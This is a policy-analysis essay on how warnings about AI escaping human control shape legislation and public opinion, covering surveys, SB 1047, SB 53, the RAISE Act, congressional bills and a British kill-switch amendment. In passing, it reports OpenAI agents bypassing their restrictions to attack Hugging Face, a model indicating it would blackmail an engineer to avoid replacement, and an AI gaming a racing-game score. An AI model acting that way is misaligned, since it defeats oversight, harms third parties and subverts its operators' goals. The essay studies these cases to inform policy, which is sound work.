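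The survey went to 7,355 legislators after the email experiment, and 129 (about 2%) responded, from 44 states. They were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Of those who responded, 65% were Republican, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about the danger. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than one that would not be too hard to address. About 65% of all respondents wanted regulation to start immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed about how to regulate. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight or industry self-regulation. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less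 likely than Democrats to support giving government more capacity and expertise in AI.

Idaho's 2019 law on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial shows how a sponsor can avoid a partisan fight. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, and his supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents replied that there was no such bias, or that the existing bail system was the real injustice. Chaney then complained instead that nobody could "see inside the black box". The legislature removed the requirement to show that the software was free from bias, kept the requirement to give the public access to its workings, and passed the bill unanimously.

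In Illinois, by contrast, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. But two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired.

Colorado's 2021 bill on insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote after a dispute about racial discrimination that set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups. No academics testified. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and it won some Republican votes, although its rules were stricter than many Republicans usually accept. Respondents from both parties in the survey also ranked academics second among the groups they would listen to on AI's ethical effects.

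On this account, alarm divides legislators only when someone connects it with an old dispute or with a remedy that one party dislikes. The fear of losing control of AI is therefore less likely to divide them, because the parties haven't spent decades fighting over it. The bills in Congress mostly fit this account. The Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 each began with one sponsor from each party. The Sanders–Casar ban, with its new federal department and its attack on "AI oligarchs", has no known Republican backer in Congress.

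But finding sponsors from both parties is easier than keeping their support. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus" that would not survive detailed rules. Almost any legislator can agree that people should stay in control of AI, and they may start to disagree only when they have to decide which official can switch it off. To get Idaho's unanimous vote, the sponsor gave up the part of the bill that dealt with bias.

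The researchers studied only bills that became law, which they acknowledge limits their conclusions. If an alarming message had turned one party against a bill and killed it, their study would not include it. Legislators in 2019 also lacked clear signals about AI from their party leaders. Republicans have had a clear signal since September 2026, when Trump called the danger a hoax, though he has since said he doesn't mind guardrails.

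Other research is mixed on how much party control mattered in those years. The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that states under full Democratic control were more inclined to adopt AI policies. But Jacobson and colleagues cite work by Parinandi and others as finding that unemployment and inflation explained adoption better than one party's control did. Parinandi's data end in 2022, and he calls his study "already dated".

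### What a gloomy speech does to voters

Alarmed voters could demand action from legislators. Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about it, but worried people may still do nothing. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would act by giving them something to sign.

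A survey in late 2024 included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a short statement by a fictitious politician about automation and AI, and a control group read nothing. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two. None of the statements was about AI escaping human control.

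In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Alarm about jobs therefore changed opinion modestly, and perhaps only during the survey.

The researchers also offered everyone a choice of three petitions on the petition website Change.org. About 43% (roughly 4,900 people) said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% (roughly 340) did. More than half of those who signed chose the balanced petition, and 36% chose the pessimistic one.

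Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign. The paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, concludes that political talk about AI shifts policy preferences but lowers engagement overall. This supports the view that it is easier to get people to agree with an alarming message than to act on it. The finding might not hold for a danger that feels more urgent than unemployment, but many people may find an escaped AI less urgent than that.

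The results count against the claim that alarm divides people. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who started with a favourable view of the technology, and the optimistic statement had more effect on those who started with an unfavourable one, so the two groups moved closer together. But the researchers used a fictitious politician so that nobody would recognise a real leader, which also removed a likely source of division. Outside the study, voters hear about AI from politicians such as Sanders or Trump and know which side each is on.

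### What the autumn polls measured

By September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to an AP-NORC poll that AP reported. AP also reported that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. This is the closest the polls come to measuring fear of losing control, but it is easy to agree with, since few people would tell a pollster that they want AI out of human control. Agreeing also doesn't commit anyone to supporting a particular law or accepting its drawbacks.

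"Too fast" is even vaguer, because people may say it out of worry about jobs, electricity prices, fake videos or rogue agents, and each worry calls for different legislation. The resignations, the executives' call for a slowdown and Trump's reply also all came in September, so even if the figure had risen since spring, a single rise could not show which of them caused it.

NBC's midterm exit poll, with its 56% for "AI and data centers", causes more confusion because it seems to connect fear of AI with actual votes. The poll question is not strong enough evidence for Lau and colleagues' claim that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy".

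Pollsters call this a double-barrelled question because it covers two subjects but allows only one answer. If 56 of 100 voters say the subject mattered, 50 might have been thinking of a data center near their homes and its effect on their electricity bills, and six of AI itself, or the reverse. The published result would be the same either way. Some of those who meant AI will have been thinking about jobs, children's use of chatbots or fraud. The share who feared losing control of AI could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 56%.

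The question doesn't show what voters wanted, either. A construction worker who hopes a data center will bring jobs and a neighbour who wants to stop it could both call the subject a major factor. The question also doesn't show that anyone changed their vote, because people who had already chosen a candidate for other reasons can still say that an issue mattered.

NBC could have separated the two subjects by asking a random half of its sample about AI and the other half about data centers. Those who said AI mattered could then have chosen what worried them from a list that included loss of control. Such a question would still rely on voters' own explanations, but legislators would know which concerns voters meant.

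Politicians may act on the poll anyway. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that supports compulsory audits of AI developers, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier, partly because the public had become more engaged. If members of Congress believe that voters want AI regulated, that belief can help a bill advance even if the evidence for it is poor. But a member who reads the 56% as anger about electricity prices will work on a bill about data centers rather than one about escaped agents.

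### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the claims about alarm by randomly assigning legislators to receive a message about losing control of AI and then measuring an outcome that counts in a legislature. Researchers have run such experiments on other subjects. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive policy research about pending proposals. He told the Niskanen Center that he worked for a caucus in an unnamed Southern legislature, where he met about 75 legislators and had briefings ready on 16 real bills.

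A version for AI could use the Hugging Face breach. All the legislators would receive a fair summary of the same bill from the same sender. One group would also read an account of the breach that stressed how the agents escaped OpenAI's control. Another would also read an account that gave the same facts but presented the breach as a company's security failure, and a control group would get only the summary. The researchers would then check public records for who cosponsored the bill by a fixed date and who voted for it, so the study would not depend on legislators answering a survey.

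If alarm leads legislators to act, those who read about escaping agents should cosponsor and vote for the bill more often than the other groups. If it only gets their attention, they should ask for more meetings and open more links but support the bill no more often. If it divides the parties, the message should raise support among Democrats and lower it among Republicans. The researchers would have to assign legislators at random within each party. They would also have to announce the comparison between parties in advance, so that they could not search the results for any group whose support happened to change.

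Half of each group could receive a bill that only requires companies to report incidents, and the other half a bill that also lets an official order a shutdown. This would test the suggestion by Jacobson and colleagues that legislators who agree about the danger can still disagree about the remedy. If Republicans who read the same warning backed the reporting bill but not the shutdown bill, they would be objecting to the shutdown power rather than the warning.

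The main practical difficulty is finding enough legislators to study. Suppose that 5% of legislators would cosponsor the bill anyway and the warning raised this to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,200 legislators in each group. Two groups would include well over half of all the state legislators in the country, and similar bills would have to be pending in many states at once. An experiment that split the 435 members of the US House into two groups could reliably detect an effect only if the warning more than doubled the share who cosponsored, from 5% to 12% or 13%. Votes might be easier to study if the effect is large. If support started at 50%, detecting a 20-point increase, like the one Bergan reports for smoke-free workplaces, would require only about 90 legislators in each group.

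Legislators also talk to one another and, according to the Niskanen Center discussion, tend to take cues from well-informed colleagues. A member who read the warning might therefore persuade one who didn't, and the experiment would then understate the effect. Assigning the same message to everyone in a chamber would reduce this problem, but there are only 99 state legislative chambers, so a small effect would be even harder to detect.

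Nearly every legislator has now heard of the breach, so the experiment would measure only the effect of one more warning. Campaigners still need to know that effect when deciding how to write to legislators. Groups such as ControlAI already brief parliamentarians about this risk, and no group can meet them all in the same week. A group could run much of this experiment at little extra cost by randomly choosing which half to meet first, then comparing how many in each half had backed a bill before the second half's meetings began.

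## What was enacted in the United States

In 2024 and again in 2025, California state senator Scott Wiener asked the legislature to act on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Because the bills addressed much the same concern with different remedies, comparing them comes close to an experiment that no one has run, in which legislators get the same warning about AI with different remedies attached. Both decisions came before the Hugging Face breach, so they can't show how an incident affects legislation.

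### SB 1047 and SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and state in writing when it would do so. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The developer could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

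The bill also covered companies that rent out computing power. They would have had to check whether a customer renting enough computing power to train such a model intended to do so, and to be able to shut down the machines that customer was using. None of the main federal bills of 2026 clearly does as much about a model running on somebody else's computers.

SB 53 mostly replaced these requirements with disclosure.

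| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down before training starts | No requirement |
| Release | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
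| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Final votes | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 |

The bills also differed in how much a developer could owe. Under SB 1047, the state attorney general could have held developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A developer that broke the law and hurt someone with a model that took $1 billion of computing to train could have owed $100 million for a first violation, plus damages. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for even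 the smallest company subject to its main duties.

### What happened to the warning

SB 1047's definitions do not use the phrase "loss of control". Its findings mention "human controls", but the danger they describe is people using AI to make weapons. SB 53 names loss of control in both its findings and its definitions. Members voting on it could also read about this risk in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee's examples include an AI that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing, and a model that, in a test, indicated it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The committee compares such systems to the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", but acknowledges that experts disagree considerably about the extent of the risk.

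So the warning about losing control became more explicit as the duties became weaker. In Entman's terms, Wiener kept the problem and changed the remedy. He also changed his public case for the bill, talking about "commonsense guardrails" and supporting innovation. The slogan for SB 53 was "trust but verify".

The difference between the two bills is clearest in the duty to report incidents. Under SB 1047, an incident was anything that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", the escape of a model's weights, and a critical failure of technical controls. The definition did not require that anyone be hurt, and it had no exception for testing.

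If SB 1047 had been in force in 2026, OpenAI might well have had to report what its agents did. The company could have argued that a break-in with little lasting damage did not increase the risk of mass casualties. But its agents had bypassed their restrictions and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, which fits SB 1047's definition of a reportable incident better than it fits any definition in SB 53. If the events that OpenAI staff saw in late May had also qualified, OpenAI would have had to report them to the Attorney General within three days, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

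An earlier version of SB 53 was also broader. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Wiener's bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and one of the changes limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The condition about death or bodily injury, which let the Hugging Face breach go unreported in California, therefore appears to be a concession to the bill's opponents. Other changes in the same period removed outside audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' assessments of internally used models unavailable to the public.

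### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not dismiss the danger. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. His objections were to the remedy:

- By covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might turn out to be as dangerous.
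- It took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large one.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

Newsom's objection to size thresholds can't explain why he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 also reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it leaves out small developers even more deliberately. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations pointed this out in 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The experts Newsom had appointed to study the question had also advised against thresholds based on a developer's size.

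SB 53 did meet Newsom's other two objections, at least in part. A duty to publish a plan is not a stringent standard, so it matters less if the law applies it too widely. Newsom could also now cite a study. After the veto, he asked a group of academics to report on how California should regulate frontier models, and the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as following the group's recommendations. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders.

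The experts' report does not fully explain the law either. It stressed independent evaluation of safety measures, but legislators sided with the opposition and dropped the audits from SB 53.

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) also emphasised the lack of a comprehensive federal AI policy. There was none a year earlier either, when he wrote in his veto message that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". The more important differences are probably that SB 53 cost companies much less than the vetoed bill would have and that one of the leading developers wanted it.

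### Who opposed the bills

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Ro Khanna and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Khanna now co-sponsors the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence, which goes much further than SB 1047. He seems to have changed his view of acceptable remedies more than any other legislator in this account, although the two bills came two years apart and other things changed besides the evidence on AI.

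Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter that the committee quotes, it praised the bill for using disclosure rather than "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and said the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did. That makes the bill easy to support, but it also suggests the law would change little at those companies. Anthropic argues that without the law, competition might tempt companies to disclose less. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

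The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed SB 53. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations, and complained that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error.

The votes suggest that legislators' opinions changed less than the outcome did. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate passed SB 53 37–0 in May 2025, but the bill then mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. After Wiener added the duties on developers, the Senate approved the final version 29–8, almost the same margin as for SB 1047. In the Assembly, support rose from 48 of the 80 members for SB 1047 to 59 for SB 53. Overriding a veto there takes 54 votes, six more than SB 1047 received.

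### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul took nearly all the time that state law gave her to decide on the bill. Technology companies lobbied against it, and in November a political action committee funded partly by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it would oppose the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, in the midterms. Hochul first proposed replacing almost all of the text with that of California's SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed to start from SB 53 and keep some of New York's stricter provisions. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on condition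 that the legislature amend it in the new year. The law was final by the following spring and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments removed the ban on deploying dangerous models and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the requirement that companies describe their safety measures "in detail". They also kept a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that oversees compliance and that developers pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law.

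New York's definition of an incident follows California's, including the condition that a loss of control must cause death or injury to count. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but it applies to the same few events.

Both governors accepted that the risk was real, and both used a veto or the threat of one to get a disclosure law instead of a prohibition. The two outcomes aren't independent evidence, though, because Hochul copied much of SB 53.

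### The laws of 2026

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual audits, restoring a requirement that Wiener had given up and that SB 53 lacks. The bill was probably not written in response to OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, because Illinois legislators normally finish their regular session at the end of May, before the attack. If the news arrived before the signing, though, it may have made the bill easier to sign.

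California followed in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. These are the only state laws discussed here that could have passed after OpenAI's disclosure, since the California legislature works until the end of August in even-numbered years. But both bills were introduced in February 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify that AI models met safety standards. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would originally have had AI auditors enrol with the state, so that the public could report misconduct by them.

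The history of the two proposals is better evidence that the breach did not prompt them than that it had no influence on them. California legislators can rewrite a bill completely in its last weeks, as Wiener did with much of SB 53, so an old bill number is a poor guide to the final wording. Comparing the texts from before and after 21 July would show whether members changed anything that the breach had exposed.

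An auditor checks whether a company keeps its promises, and might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment leaked. But audits do not by themselves give anyone the power to stop a model. Since SB 53, states have begun to write outside checks back into law, but they have not revived SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model.

### Loss-of-control bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had enacted no law on losing control of AI. The AI Kill Switch Act and the testing bill, S. 2938, were still in committee. In July, the House Science Committee approved eleven bills from the same draft as the FRONTIER Act, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

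John Kennedy and Mark Warner tried to move faster in the Senate by seeking unanimous consent, but both of their bills had been blocked by the start of October. A single objection is enough to block such a request, so the failed attempts don't show how a majority would have voted.

Congress's most important decision for AI safety law may have been to let the states regulate AI. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the Republicans' budget bill. The House had already approved a version that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Those terms would have threatened New York's bill, which had passed in June, and SB 53, which Wiener was about to expand.

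The margin makes senators' opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, was among the 99 because a compromise had collapsed and the provision was going to lose. Many of the objections concerned children's safety online, performers' rights to their voices and the powers of the states. The vote shows that senators would not block state law without a federal law to replace it, but it is very little evidence of what they thought about rogue AI.

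That question has divided Congress ever since. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws, appeals to companies that would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Supporters of a weak federal bill can also offer it in exchange for votes. Lori Trahan's proposal to override only state laws weaker than the federal one would remove most of what they can offer, which may be partly why Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

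### What Congress did move

While the safety bills waited in committee, both chambers passed a large bill called the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). It speeds up approvals for projects on federal land, including data centers and renewable energy, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk*. The House passed it 249–176 on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favour.

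Reports of the Senate vote differ. KUNC gives 62–33 on 20 November. *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives 63–32 on 19 November, but its breakdown of the votes in favour (47 Republicans, 14 Democrats and one independent) adds up to 62. Either count exceeds the 60 votes the bill needed. Congress then sent the bill to President Trump, who had signalled that he would sign it.

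The bill sets deadlines of one year for shorter environmental reviews and two years for full ones. Opponents of a project have 150 days to sue, and courts can halt work only in limited circumstances. The most disputed provisions restrict the government's ability to revoke permits that an earlier administration granted. Those provisions would make it harder for a future president to slow AI by withdrawing permits for data centers, although Congress could still pass a moratorium like the one Sanders proposed in March.

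Congress passed BAAJA within weeks of an election in which many voters were angry about data centers. Its supporters presented it as a bill about energy and housing prices, and few of them needed to mention AI.

Unlike the loss-of-control bills, BAAJA also came out of negotiations over permits that had lasted the whole two-year Congress. The negotiators, who were the leading members of both parties on two Senate committees, put their text into a tax bill that the House had already passed, and the president supported it. By contrast, the Kill Switch Act was four months old and came from two members of the House.

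The United States also tightened chip export controls quickly after a scandal. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in November to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for Megaspeed, a data center company already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The story first appeared on 29 October. By 16 November the Commerce Department had issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centers, and a week later it put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist.

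Members of Congress circulated language from four existing bills for the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions, but Congress had not adopted any by 1 December.

The scandal is a useful comparison for the Hugging Face breach because both were sudden and embarrassed a leading American company. But officials responding to the scandal could already use export controls, and legislators had a bill that was almost certain to pass. The remedy also fitted the fear of China, because the argument that America must win the AI race supports a law that stops Nvidia from supplying Chinese competitors, whereas it works against a law that might slow OpenAI.

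### The White House's alternatives

The Trump administration tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025, weeks after the Senate's 99–1 vote, the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan withholding federal money from states with "burdensome AI regulations", though states could still pass "prudent laws", according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The department announced a task force for these lawsuits the following month.

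An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Lawyers have suggested that it could argue that a duty to publish safety plans forces companies to speak, or that differing state rules burden trade between states. The argument that federal policy already displaces state law looks weaker, because Congress has enacted no law on the subject. The threat of a lawsuit did not stop New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, or Illinois, which passed its law the next year.

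SB 53 also makes it easier, in one respect, for federal rules to replace California's. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Newsom pointed to this provision in his signing message and urged legislators to align the law with any federal standards while keeping its level of protection. California would therefore have little reason to defend its own law if Congress passed a strong one.

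After the breach, the White House offered a voluntary agreement instead of a statute. AP reported that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord goes further than SB 53 on auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Under SB 53, too, a company chooses its own safety measures, but California can fine it for breaking its own framework or making false statements about catastrophic risk.

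Hawley and Chris Murphy announced their liability bill on the same day. The accord may have weakened support for bills like theirs by giving hesitant members a reason to wait, which is one way Kingdon thought a policy window could close. But the election recess began at about the same time and would have stopped most bills anyway.

### Frame, industry, party and veto

Framing alone does not explain these outcomes. Newsom accepted the warning behind SB 1047 but vetoed the bill, and loss of control appeared more prominently in the weaker law he signed. The warning still had an effect. Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, and because he vetoed it while agreeing that the state must act, he was under some pressure to accept another bill. Wiener's bill may have done more to put the subject on California's agenda than to determine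 what the law said.

Support from leading developers plausibly explains why SB 53 and the final RAISE Act became law. Anthropic supported both, and their sponsors removed the strictest duties before enactment. But those changes may have led to the support, in which case the companies were approving a result that the governors had already imposed. Industry support was not enough in Congress, where OpenAI asked for safety legislation in September and got none. It is also not always necessary, since several trade groups opposed SB 53 to the end.

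California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures, so Democratic control may make such a law possible. It may not make one likely, because Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 after a Democratic legislature had passed it. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more states in November, so the next two years will provide a better test.

The number of people who could stop a bill best explains what was enacted. In California and New York, the decision was the governor's once the legislature had voted, and each governor wanted concessions in return for signing. In Congress, a committee chair, the leaders who schedule votes, 41 senators or the president can all block a contested bill. A bill can get past all of them when it has time, sponsors from both parties and a willing president, as BAAJA did. The safety bills had sponsors from both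 parties but little time, and Trump spent September calling the danger a hoax.

This explanation also accounts for what the state laws contain. Those who could block a bill mostly left its description of the danger unchanged and bargained over what companies would have to do about it. This conclusion rests on a handful of bills, two of them closely related, and on the public statements of governors who may have had reasons they did not state. The conclusion would be wrong if a governor or president who had refused strict duties accepted them after an incident while the industry still objected. Newsom had a chance to do so in September 2026, but SB 813 and AB 1405 began as bills about who checks AI companies, and neither originally required the shutdown capability he had refused two years earlier.

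## What happened in other legislatures

British governments have acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI since 2023 but have not produced a law on the most powerful models. A prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons faces few of the obstacles that stop bills in Washington. There is no 60-vote hurdle or presidential veto, and the House of Lords can delay most government bills but not kill them. If the number of people who can block a bill were all that mattered, Britain should have been among the first countries to legislate on loss of control.

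### MI5's warning

On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warned in his annual speech on threats of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He called himself a tech optimist and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm. According to the House of Lords Library, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted the warning in a question for debate on 8 January 2026, which asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable".

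A debate of this kind ends with a minister's reply rather than a vote, so it couldn't change the law. McCallum may not have been the only one who prompted it. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, says its work led to two Lords debates on the subject (Andrea, 2026). One was presumably Fairfax's. Both explanations could be true, since a peer who already worried about AI would find it easier to raise the subject once the head of MI5 had done so.

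Labour's 2024 manifesto had pledged binding regulation for the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models, and a minister said in March 2025 that a public consultation would follow "in due course". The House of Lords Library reports that by December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, preferred to legislate on particular problems and did not commit to a comprehensive AI bill. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), an opinion piece from the following spring, complains that there had been no bill and no consultation. Ministers had some excuse for waiting, because experts then agreed, according to the Library's briefing, that AI systems could not yet undermine human control.

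### A power to shut down data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, tried to add a shutdown power to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on how essential services protect their computer systems. A cross-party group tabled his amendment, new clause 12, on 18 March 2026 with the support of 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. Computer Weekly called the amendment a "kill switch" and reported that ControlAI backed it.

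The clause would have allowed a minister to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an emergency. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official record of the debate, includes the full text. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
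- an AI system in a data centre had caused this or contributed to it, whether or not it acted autonomously;
- the result was reasonably likely to be large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe large-scale harm to human life.

Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey such an order, keep a secure line open to the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have had to explain any order to Parliament within seven days. Every six months, the government would have reported on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

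Orders under Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch Act would go to the company that operates a model, while orders under Sobel's clause would have gone to whoever runs the data centre, so the clause could have reached a stolen copy of a model in Britain. The clause also had no exception for tests, but it covered only AI that was available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. OpenAI had not released the main model behind the Hugging Face breach, so the clause would probably not have applied to that model even if it had been running in a British data centre.

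The Commons debated the bill on 16 June, five weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. Several of the MPs who spoke before Sobel used the phrase "kill switch", but they meant hidden switches in imported Chinese devices, which they saw as a danger because people in Beijing might use them. One said that Norway and Denmark had discovered such switches in hundreds of buses.

According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), MPs voted on only three amendments that day, all concerning foreign governments or reliance on foreign technology. The government defeated each by at least 84 votes. New clause 12 dropped out of the bill without a vote, so nobody knows how many MPs would have supported it.

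### ControlAI's briefings

Sobel drafted the clause with help from ControlAI, which had spent more than a year bluntly warning British politicians that superintelligence could kill everyone. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the group's campaign statement, according to García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. They signed even though a few MPs and their staff, when shown the statement, had said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

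García Martínez, who leads this work for ControlAI, gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. About 42% were for members of the Commons, 35% for members of the Lords, and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI wrote to every member, without contacts or introductions, and met those who agreed.

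The short statement begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs want "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. It then contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security", and ends with a call for Britain to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

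By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put the number at more than 125 on 30 July, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The totals suggest that growth in support had slowed, although García Martínez writes that it was spreading "faster and faster". ControlAI had passed 100 signatories by late December 2025, after a little over a year, and added about 25 in the next four months or so, a lower monthly rate than in the first year.

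The fullest assessment of the campaign is by lgonza (2026) and a co-author, who compare it with eight other British campaigns and call it one of the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. The assessment isn't independent, because both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They disclose these ties and let ControlAI comment on a draft. They end by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money.

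Their figures support a more modest conclusion. About 93 of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so roughly 46 MPs signed in 16 months. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, more than twice as many per month. However, it had a popular cause and an early signature from Boris Johnson. The 16-month count also starts in December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. lgonza makes a stronger case on resources, because about three people did the work and most of those they met were new to the subject.

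### What the signatures measure

ControlAI says that about half of the politicians it briefs go on to support its campaign. In the evaluation, the figure is 48.5% for those who did not support it before the meeting. Neither figure can measure how persuasive the warning is.

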